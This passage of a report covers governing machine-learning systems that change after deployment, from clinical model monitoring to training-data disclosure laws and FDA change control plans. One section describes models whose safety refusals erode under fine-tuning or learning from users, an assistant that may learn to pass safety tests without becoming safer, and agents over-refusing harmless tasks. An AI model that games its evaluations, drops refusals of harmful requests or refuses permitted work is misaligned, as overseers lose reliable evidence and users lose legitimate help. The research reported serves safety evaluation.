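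In one illustration, the old version ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 28, so the AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. But the new version gets one of the original 26 wrong, which makes its compatibility 25/26, or 0.96. A high AUC limits how low compatibility can go. The new version makes only two mistakes in total, so it must still rank at least 24 of those 26 correctly.

Ötles and colleagues tested the measure on 8,577 intensive-care patients. They developed an original model on 1,000 of them and updates on another 5,000, compared the two on the rest, and repeated the process 40 times. For each original model, they trained 150 ordinary updates and selected the best by a combination of AUC and compatibility. The selected updates correctly ranked 94.7% of the pairs of patients that the original model had ranked correctly. This rose to 96.6% when the researchers instead added a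 penalty during training for misranking such pairs.

The gain of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.5) means about a third fewer broken pairs. The AUC was 0.009 lower, which was not statistically significant, but the interval extended to a loss of 0.030, so the penalty may have worsened the model's performance. No doctors took part, and Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good compatibility score. The patients were split at random, so the study does not show how much compatibility a hospital would have to give up to adapt to changed conditions.

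### Reusing the same test cases

Checking an update for broken cases requires a stored test set. Reusing the same set for every release makes it a less independent test, because whenever developers choose a version for its score on the set, they fit their choices slightly to it. *Trusting our machines* warns that data held out only after developers have chosen inputs and settings no longer provide an independent test.

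Suppose developers compare 20 versions on 1,000 stored cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance alone spreads their scores by about one percentage point. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 91.8% on average. The hospital releases that version expecting 91.8% accuracy and gets 90%. The next year, a candidate with a true accuracy of 91% will probably score below the recorded 91.8%, so the hospital may reject a real improvement.

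Real versions share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Models scored several points lower on the new images, but their order barely changed, and Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder rather than to reuse of the old ones. Old test cases also lose value because patients and equipment change. An operator can keep them to see what changed between versions but needs new cases to estimate the current version's accuracy.

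### Monitoring a model that changes outcomes

After full release, the hospital keeps monitoring the model's results. Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, so the hospital might count only untreated patients. But as doctors come to trust the model, they treat more of the high-risk patients, which leaves fewer of them in the count.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model predicts a 10% risk for 100 patients each year and a 40% risk for another 100. It warns doctors only about the second group. In the second year, the true risk in the low-risk group doubles, and doctors also begin to act on most of the warnings:

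| | Untreated, prediction 10% | Of these, deteriorated | Untreated, prediction 40% | Of these, deteriorated | Error rate among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 32 | 32% |
| Year 2 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 27% |

The error rate counts low-risk patients who deteriorated and high-risk patients who did not. It falls even though the model has become much worse for half of the patients, because most of the hard-to-predict high-risk patients are no longer counted.

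In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) avoid this by tracking conditional performance, which here means the outcomes of untreated patients with a given prediction. In the table, patients with a 10% prediction deteriorated 10% of the time in the first year and 20% in the second. The change is obvious regardless of how many high-risk patients the doctors treated.

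Feng and colleagues use a cumulative-sum chart to detect such changes early. In its simplest form, the software records each untreated patient's outcome as 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not, subtracts the predicted probability of deterioration, and adds the result to a running total. If the predictions are right, the total fluctuates around zero. After 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, it would typically be within about 3 of zero. If their true risk is 20%, each patient adds 0.1 on average, and the total reaches about 10.

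Nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, so the software finds the largest total over any stretch of patients up to the present and raises an alarm when that total passes a limit. It sets the limit by simulating outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed, and choosing a value that keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at, say, 10%. The full method also estimates the model's initial calibration, so it can detect a change even if the model was never perfectly calibrated.

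This works only if one of two assumptions holds about how doctors choose whom to treat. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the choice is unrelated to how each patient would have fared without treatment. This is true if doctors follow the prediction alone, and the chart can also allow for other recorded facts that they use. The second is that doctors do pick out the sicker patients for treatment, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, suppose 40% of patients with a 40% prediction would deteriorate if none were treated, but only 30% of those whom doctors leave untreated do. The bias is constant if that figure stays at 30%. If doctors became better at spotting the sickest patients, it might fall to 25%, which could trigger a false alarm or hide a real rise in risk. A hospital cannot confirm either assumption from its ordinary records.

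Greater trust in the model also delays the chart's alarm, because it leaves fewer untreated high-risk patients to learn from. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that had become most inaccurate for high-risk patients and found that more trust generally led to a later alarm. They also tested a chart that weights untreated patients to represent all patients. At the highest level of trust, this comparison chart detected nothing.

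They also replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco through a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia. When they monitored a locked version from December 2019, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery. A version that kept retraining, monitored from October 2020, raised no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The different starting dates make this a poor comparison. An AUC of 0.59 is also low, and a well-calibrated model can pass this kind of monitoring even if it isn't much use.

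### Keeping a control group

The hospital could avoid most of these assumptions by withholding the model's predictions from doctors for a random group of patients. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for a certain kind of patient, but 20% deteriorate when their doctors see the warning. If 30% deteriorate in the control group, drift accounts for ten points of the 20-point gap and the warnings for the other ten. Without a control group, the hospital could not separate the two effects. The group has to be reasonably large, because with 100 patients the 30% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

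The control group's records are also safe to use for retraining. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied how many patients a health service should hold back. Holding back too few makes the next model inaccurate for everyone else, but every patient held back goes without a risk score. They proved that the total harm from both can grow more slowly than the population, in proportion to the population's size to the power 2/3.

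For example, suppose each patient held back adds one unit of loss, and the retrained model's errors add N/√n units across the whole population, where N is the number of patients and n the number held back. For 2,000 patients, the total loss is lowest when 100 are held back, at 100 + 200 = 300 units. For 16,000 patients, it is lowest when 400 are held back, at 1,200 units. With eight times as many patients, the total loss is four times as large, and the share held back falls from 5% to 2.5%.

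The ethical objection is that patients in the control group give up something that may help them, mostly for the benefit of future patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses this in terms of avoiding harm, patients' autonomy and justice, as well as informed consent and telling patients the truth. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial on the grounds that experts do not know which treatment is better. This justification is weaker when a hospital already relies on a model, because it presumably believes the model helps.

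But that belief often rests on accuracy figures rather than evidence that patients do better. If nobody has shown that a model improves outcomes, it is hard to claim that the control group is losing a known benefit. The objection is much stronger for a model that has reduced deaths in a trial. In that case, the hospital could give the control group the old version of the model instead of no model. That would show whether the update helped, but the old version would still influence those patients' outcomes, so the hospital could not use their records as data unaffected by the model.

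Some researchers are looking for alternatives to control groups, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes are difficult to set up. The paper describes a method called CheckerBoard, which uses a stream of data to try to tell whether the model or something else caused a change. The intervention test in *Actions Have Consequences* can also run repeatedly, which is useful because a model's influence may grow as people come to trust it.

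### When safety evaluations expire

A hospital can specify which outcomes its model should predict, but evaluators of a general-purpose chatbot have to test for many kinds of harm, such as help with malicious software or weapons. They normally test one fixed version. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that these evaluations go out of date if a model learns while people use it. A safety institute might spend weeks testing a model and publish a report, but users would soon be talking to a model with different weights.

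Its main example is a coding assistant that refuses to help exploit security flaws. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason. After thousands of conversations it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Continuous testing does not fully solve this, because the assistant might also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer.

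The assistant is hypothetical, but the argument also applies to models that do not learn continuously. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and a safety report on the original may not apply to the fine-tuned version.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight openly available chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. One version of Llama 3.1 refused to explain how to rob a bank before training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, but listed the steps afterwards.

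Training on general instruction data weakened refusals in most cases, while training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. But one model, OLMo 2, had its compliance with harmful requests rise by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems. Repeating the same training on the same data with a different random seed also changed compliance, typically by 5 points and in one case by 26. An operator therefore can't assume that an update is safe just because an earlier run of the same training was.

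Other experiments found more damage from maths training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an older model, Llama 2, on maths problems, and it then complied with 66% of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same maths dataset in two models, including Llama 3.1, which kept its refusals after maths training in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Alssum and colleagues went through 5,000 maths examples three times. They had also added the safety training themselves, with only 10,000 examples, so it may have been easier to undo than a large company's.

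They also found a fairly effective remedy, which was to keep showing the model a few hundred stored safety examples during fine-tuning and penalise it for moving away from its original responses. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 66% to 0.5%, while accuracy on maths problems fell from 24.8% to 22%. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, the method kept compliance at 2.3%. But the model then refused 14.4% of harmless requests that only sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

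Safety can also decline when the weights stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents store notes on how they had completed harmless tasks and consult them later. On a test of harmful web tasks, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding general instructions of the same length had little effect, so longer inputs did not explain the increase. The notes explained how to complete tasks but not when to stop. In a separate experiment, storing examples of refusals as well made the agents safer, but they also began refusing harmless tasks.

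### Drift limits, logs and retesting

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, but it is difficult to choose what to measure. A limit on changes to the weights would miss agents that change through their stored notes. Counting changed outcomes on a fixed set of requests would include these agents, but the result depends on which requests are in the set. If 100 of 10,000 test requests are harmful, a model that goes from refusing all 100 to complying with 50 changes only 0.5% of outcomes.

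Testers can also examine a model's internal activity, which could reveal a problem before ordinary tests do. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe to the original model, a simple formula that uses this activity to classify a request as harmful or harmless. They then applied the same probe to each fine-tuned version. Just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the others. This check is fast because the model does not have to write an answer.

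The probe can also be badly misleading if it reads the wrong place. When it read the end of the user's request, it separated harmful from harmless requests as well as ever in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. Those models could still distinguish the requests but had become less likely to refuse. Even at the right place, the probe only ranks versions of the same model, so an operator cannot use one cutoff for every model. Cao and colleagues did not test models above 32 billion parameters or training by reinforcement learning, which is how Cursor updated Composer.

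A drift limit would be most valuable if it guaranteed that a model within the limit was still safe, but such guarantees may be too cautious to use. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) tested one for models that predict the results of design experiments. Once 3% of the distribution had changed, the guarantee could no longer rule out the worst possible outcome, although the actual error rate stayed within the permitted level until about 20% had changed. Retesting on the new distribution restored a valid result in all 48 cases. It is better to use drift as a trigger for retesting than to calculate how much drift is safe, and this probably holds for language models too, although the models tested were of a different kind.

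Automatic triggers for language models are at an early stage. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a system that audits a safety classifier, repairs it when it gets worse and checks the repaired version before accepting it. The researchers ran the whole cycle in only one deployment, with drift they created themselves. Makers of medical devices can already agree with the US regulator on tests for future updates.

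Update logs are the easiest of these proposals to adopt, because operators can already record which data, notes and prompts changed and when. *Context Scaling* recommends using such records to trace a harmful decision to the memory, document or model update behind it. An operator can check a stored note by removing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but it is much harder to trace a decision to a training run that combined millions of reactions into one change of weights. Removing a note also may not fix the behaviour if the agent has already used it to write others. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair those later notes, or on whether an agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

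## What disclosure of training data shows and leaves out

Few operators publish logs of their updates, but the European Union and California already require many AI developers to publish a description of their training data. Such a description can reveal things that people could not find out in any other way. It is a poor guide to how a system will treat them, though. The argument for this has three premises:

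1. A system affects people through its output at the moment when they apply for a loan, see a doctor or ask a question.
2. That output depends on the system's current parameters, the objective its developers trained it towards, its thresholds and inputs, and what people do with the result.
3. The original training data do not determine any of these for later dates.

Therefore, even a complete description of the original training data does not describe the system that affects people.

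The third premise is the most open to dispute, because training data influence a model, often for years. Someone who had a locked model's training data, training code and random seed might be able to reproduce its parameters exactly, but the data alone would not be enough. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning run on the same data with a different seed, compliance with harmful requests changed by 26 percentage points in one case.

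### Same data, different systems

Suppose two lenders buy identical copies of a credit model. One refuses applicants with a predicted default risk above 20%, and the other refuses those above 13%. For one group of applicants, the model predicts a risk of 15%, but the true risk is 8%. The first lender approves these people, sees that few default, and lowers its prediction to 8% when it retrains. The second refuses them, so it never learns that the prediction is too high. If the first lender then moves its threshold to 13%, the two lenders will have the same threshold and the same original training data, but the first will still approve these applicants and the second will still refuse them. Chance can also make identical copies diverge, as it did in the urn model of police patrols.

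Copies can also become more alike. If two systems serve the same population and retraining moves both towards the same stable model, the data each started with has little effect on the model it ends up with.

Developers can also train different models on the same data by choosing different objectives. Suppose a video site's logs contain these figures:

| | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Average time watched per click | Average time watched per showing |
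|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 200 | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Video B | 80 | 120 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

A video site could publish every row of its logs without revealing which video it will promote, because that also depends on what its model is trained to maximize. With the same logs, a model trained to maximize clicks may put one video first, while a model trained to maximize watch time puts another first. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which even the trained model is the same. A navigation service with one model of traffic will suggest different routes depending on whether it is set to minimize travel time or fuel use.

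A locked model's parameters stay the same, but its inputs can change. The breast-cancer screening system began recalling three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although its training data had not changed. If the developers had listed the equipment and software that produced their training images, the hospital could have noticed that the new software was not on the list. It would still have had to run the system on images produced with the new software to discover that recalls would triple.

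### What only the training data can show

The argument applies only to people affected by a system's output. An illustrator whose drawings a company copied to train an image generator may have a complaint whatever the generator produces today, and later retraining does not undo the copying. The original training data are what matter to the illustrator and to someone whose medical records a company used without permission.

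Disclosing training data can reveal gaps in it. If a hospital learns that a model was trained without children's records, it can avoid using the model on children, whereas an audit of outcomes might detect the problem only after the model had made mistakes. Evaluators can also check whether their test questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score is weak evidence of the model's ability.

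Public descriptions of training data may not be detailed enough to show whether a model learned from a particular work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok model learned from one of their drawings. A summary may name a dataset and the period when the company collected it, but the California law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

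### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. They describe other sources in general terms.

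Companies do not have to give the exact mix of data. For text, they choose one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest total in the middle range is 10,000 times the smallest. For data from users, they answer two yes-or-no questions, name the kinds of data and describe the products that collected it. A company that went from training on a thousand user conversations to training on a billion could give the same answers about user data.

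The form has no field for the model's objective, its thresholds or its results. It also leaves out material the model receives while answering, such as retrieved documents, unless the model learns from it. The Commission acknowledges that this material may significantly influence outputs, and developers can describe it voluntarily.

If a developer trains a released model on additional data that change the content of its training-data summary, it has to publish an updated summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A model updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer was, would go through nearly 900 versions in six months. If those versions were all trained on the same kinds of user reactions, little might change in the updated summary except the dates.

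One summary can also cover several versions of a model if its contents would be the same for each. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release, and its description applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) has a similar clause. The description is so general that it could easily remain true of versions that do not exist yet. Under the Commission's rules, OpenAI would still have to revise the summary if later training made it incomplete.

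The Astra summary names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Where the form calls for a list of domain names, OpenAI describes types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. It says it uses data from its products, including ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. A ChatGPT user can learn from this that OpenAI may train on their conversations, but not how it turns their reactions into rewards, which was the important fact about the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI could give more weight to thumbs-up ratings without changing any answer on the form.

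### How developers have complied

Developers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by January 2026, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five was a Microsoft document that resembled the form but did not mention the law. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some summaries were still very hard to find at that point, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries.

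Blankvoort and colleagues scored the first five on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had given its name and contact details as separate items. The highest scores, 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, went to the document for the Swiss model family Apertus. The Microsoft document got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data to train the model by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

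These scores measure how well developers filled in the form. A developer could get full marks and reveal nothing about how the model behaves. Bria AI's image model scored 87% and 95% partly because the company had used only licensed data, and the form requires few details about such data.

### California's law and its treatment of updates

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems offered to the public since 2022. Developers have to address 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, whether the datasets contain personal information and how they further the system's intended purpose. The topic of intended purpose comes closest to covering the training objective, but a developer can address it in general terms without stating what the training rewarded.

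As written, California's law follows updates more closely than the European one, with no six-month interval. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires a developer to post documentation before releasing any "substantial modification", defined as an update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The developer also has to give notice if data collection is ongoing, and may estimate the size of datasets that keep changing.

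The definition appears broad enough to include a new system prompt that materially changes what a chatbot does. But the developer would then have to publish documentation about training data, which the prompt did not affect, so the disclosure could come at the right time and contain no information about the change.

The first disclosures were general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the data for its systems together, so readers cannot use it to compare two OpenAI models or two versions of the same model. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing was similarly broad. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to base their disclosures on these two.

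xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and that even a partial list of its sources could help competitors choose their data. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which helps people compare systems and see where their biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief from that free-speech organization in support of the law, which argues that users need such information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

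In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. The judge criticized xAI for relying on generalizations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. Ten days later it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI.

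Biases often begin in training data, so California's point about them is reasonable. But knowing where a bias might have come from is not enough to tell whether the current version has it. Neither disclosure law would cover the lender, the hospital or the police department in the earlier examples, because their models are neither general-purpose nor generative.

### Publishing the live data as well

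If the original data go out of date, developers could keep publishing new data, since the logs of a system in use are the training data for its next version. Outsiders could then see which new cases a model had learned from, which would solve part of the problem.

The amount of data makes it difficult to audit. Cursor's Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day. An auditor who read one request per second without a break would need nearly 13 years to read one day's log. Software could search the logs much faster, but sharing them could expose programmers' private code. Similar logs at a lender or a hospital contain people's debts or diagnoses, and removing names may not protect their privacy, because a few unusual details can identify someone.

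A regulator could inspect samples in confidence, which would make both problems easier to manage, but it would still need to know the training objective. Cursor stopped Composer from making broken tool calls by changing the reward for calls it had previously discarded. The raw logs alone would not show how Cursor scored those calls. A lender's logs would also lack repayment records for the people it refused.

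### Auditing outcomes instead

Outsiders can also test what a system does without seeing its training data. Researchers compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, surveyed users, and found that the ranked feed contained more angry posts. In lending, an auditor could submit applications that differ in only one respect and compare how many are approved. Such tests measure the effect on people directly, so they are usually better than a list of datasets for detecting unfair treatment.

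But the system may change before an audit is finished. Suppose two groups have approval rates of 80% and 75%. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,100 applications per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At 50 applications a day across both groups, the audit takes 44 days.

In the earlier loan example, moving the threshold from 20% to 13% reduced approvals from 92% to 80%. If the lender made this change halfway through the audit, the auditor would measure an approval rate of 86%, which matches neither version. If the auditor had also tested one group before the change and the other after it, they would find a gap of 12 percentage points even if the lender treated both groups identically. Testing both groups every day would avoid the false gap, but the average would still describe neither version. To interpret the results, the auditor needs to know when the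 lender moved the threshold.

An audit also cannot show why results changed. A fall in approvals could come from a new model, a new threshold or a change in the applicants. An auditor who sends the same fictional applications each time can rule out a change in the applicants, but still needs information from the lender to tell whether the model or the threshold changed.

### Datasheets and model cards

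Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are one of several standard documents meant to provide such information. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. It can be much more detailed than the European summary and would be the right place to list the mammography equipment. But it describes a dataset, which different developers may use for different purposes.

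Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, describe a trained model. A card lists the version and date, the intended uses, and test results for different groups of people, and can include the decision threshold. This information is much closer to what an applicant or auditor needs. But Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a card.

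Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new model card for each version would not be enough to deal with updates. Users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same when the model behind it changes. Updates can also have effects that build up over time, and a model card does not explain why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would make them reconsider.

The first two problems seem fixable, because an operator could display the version number and compare each card with the previous one. The lack of reasons is a better objection, because a series of cards might show that a coding assistant had begun to edit less code without showing that its developers had stopped penalizing it for asking unnecessary questions.

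### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, which record what a system's designers are trying to optimize and how this changes. The name comes from reinforcement learning, but they intend the reports for any system that operators repeatedly retrain. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper on public policy, presents them as a complement to datasheets, which describe the data, and model cards, which describe the model.

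A Reward Report has six parts:

| Part | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system, and from when |
| Optimization intent | Which measures count towards the reward, which ones the designers only monitor, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How often the system is retrained, and which data the designers discard |
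| Evaluation | How they tested it, and how far the tests apply to real use |
| Maintenance | When they will review the report, what would trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes |

The log of changes is the main difference from other documents. Each entry gives the date of an update and the reason for it, and the designers compare what happened with what they had expected.

Such a report could have drawn attention to some of the failures described earlier. Cursor would have had to state in the implementation section that it discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and a reader might have asked what Composer would learn from that. OpenAI would have had to list thumbs-up ratings in the optimization intent section as a new part of GPT-4o's reward, and explain why it didn't monitor sycophancy. The companies might still not have foreseen the problems, but their decisions would have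 been on record.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. Writing it raised questions that the model card had not settled, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. This example shows what a report can contain, but it is not evidence that reports prevent harm. Designers also write the reports on their own systems, so they may leave out embarrassing information or stop updating the reports.

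### Publishing the code

In March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations. Soon afterwards it published the weights it used to combine predictions about how a user would react to a post. The weight was 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and −369 for a report of abuse.

These weights show how strongly Twitter's ranking favors replies over likes, which no description of its training data would have revealed. A like counts for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The two reactions add 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077 to its score. Post B, with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, gets 0.145 and ranks higher. If a like counted for 5 instead of 0.5, A would rank higher, with 0.527 to B's 0.235.

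Outsiders could not calculate a real post's score from the weights Twitter published. The score depended on predictions from a neural network with about 48 million parameters, which Twitter trained continuously on users' reactions, and the company did not publish the parameters or the data. It also said it adjusted the weights from time to time, so the published ones described the feed only until the next adjustment. In January 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish new code for the platform, now called X, every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. Accurate notes would help most users more than the code.

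Other operators may refuse to publish any code. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how trade secrecy prevents people from investigating discrimination by algorithms. US courts have denied defendants access to the source code of software that produced evidence against them. But an operator can describe the effects of a change without revealing the code.

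### A specimen change record

A useful change record would combine a few facts from each of these documents. The sample record below uses invented figures and covers two versions of the lending system. A quarter of the applicants have less than three years of credit history. The overall numbers come from the earlier example in which the lender's borrowing costs rose.

| | Version 7.2 | Version 7.3 |
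|---|---|---|
| In use from | 2 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| What changed | Model refitted on newer loans | Threshold only |
| Reason | More defaults than predicted | Lender's borrowing costs rose |
| Data window | Loans made in 2022 and 2023, followed for two years | Same |
| Objective | Lowest log loss in predicting default within two years | Same |
| Threshold | Refuse above 20% | Refuse above 13% |
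| Inputs, other rules and staff review | As in version 7.1 | Same |
| Approved: history under three years | 84% | 56% |
| Approved: longer history | 95% | 88% |
| Predicted defaults among those approved: history under three years | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Predicted defaults among those approved: longer history | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| First complete repayment results | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| Refused applicants approved at random | None | None |

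Both versions were trained on the same data, so a second data disclosure would add nothing. The record shows that the approval rate fell by 28 percentage points for applicants with short histories, but by only about seven points for the others. Someone who saw only the overall approval rate, which fell from 92% to 80%, would miss this difference. If the lender also printed the version number on its letters, someone approved in June and refused in October could find out that the threshold had changed.

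The last two rows give limits of the evidence. The default rates are only predictions until 2028, and the lender won't learn whether the people it refused would have defaulted. When the actual rates are known, the lender should add them to the old entries, because a record with only predictions could make a badly calibrated model look good.

Publishing such a record has drawbacks. Applicants who know the exact threshold may game the system more easily, so a lender might give that figure only to its regulator and publish the approval rates. Groups have to be large enough that nobody can identify a person from the results. Results by race are harder to produce because, outside mortgage lending, US lenders are generally not allowed to ask an applicant's race and would have to estimate it. Where regulators require operators to reassess a system after a major change, the operator should already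 have much of the information.

A system that changes every few hours needs a different schedule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that continual learning has no natural boundary between one version and the next. Software could save an entry every day and alert staff when results for any group move by more than a set amount. People would write down the reasons for changes in the objective, which should be much less frequent than changes in the weights.

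An outside auditor could check the record by sending test applications and comparing the decisions with the stated threshold. The auditor could use the dates in the record to identify which version made each decision, so a change during the audit would no longer invalidate the results.

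## Legal rules for systems that change after approval

The law determines whether an operator needs permission before changing a deployed system. Regulators usually approve one version of a product, which the company submits with its test results. They can insist on reviewing each retrained version, or they can agree to certain changes in advance. Reviewing every version takes time, while agreeing in advance means relying on tests that nobody at the regulator has seen.

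### Plans for changing medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices by several routes. One route, 510(k), requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA generally requires a further submission when a company needs to change an authorised device. For AI software, this could mean a new submission after every significant retraining.

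The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make the changes in the plan without asking again. The current guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024 and recommends the same three parts:

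- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also covers how often the company expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether all users will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company has to fix the pass marks in advance.
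- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

A plan can cover retraining on newer data, support for additional equipment, or better performance for a particular group of patients, but it cannot change what the device is for. In the 2024 version, the FDA gives the example of software that analyses images of skin lesions for doctors. Under its plan, the company can extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification. The company would need a new submission to use heat-sensing cameras, which are not in the plan, or to offer the software directly to patients.

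A company also needs a new submission if it makes a planned change in a way its plan doesn't cover. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The choice of standard can affect results considerably. The reported accuracy of Epic's sepsis model, for example, depended heavily on how the company defined sepsis. If a company departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped.

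### A planned change, step by step

The FDA also describes software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer's plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original version's. The FDA leaves the figures blank. For illustration, the original version might detect 90% of unstable patients and sound a false alarm for 20% of stable ones, with a sensitivity margin of three percentage points.

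The company collects new data as its protocol describes, keeps the test patients separate from the training patients, and retrains the model. In the test, the new version detects 895 of 1,000 unstable patients, or 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval has a lower bound of 87.6%, above the 87% minimum. False alarms fall to 15% of stable patients. The company can therefore release the update without asking the FDA. It revises the labelling, informs users and keeps a record of the change.

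If the company had tested only 400 unstable patients and detected the same 89.5%, the lower end of the interval would have been 86.5%. The update would have failed, and the company would have had to record the failure and keep the old version in use.

Suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The company's plan contains no method for testing forecasts, so the company needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability. That requirement seems sensible, because doctors who act on a forecast can change the data for the next version.

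At least one company has used a plan to update diagnostic software. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, which is used to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The update had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. For subgroups of patients, it had to do no worse than the previous version, within a margin.

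### Why few AI devices have a plan

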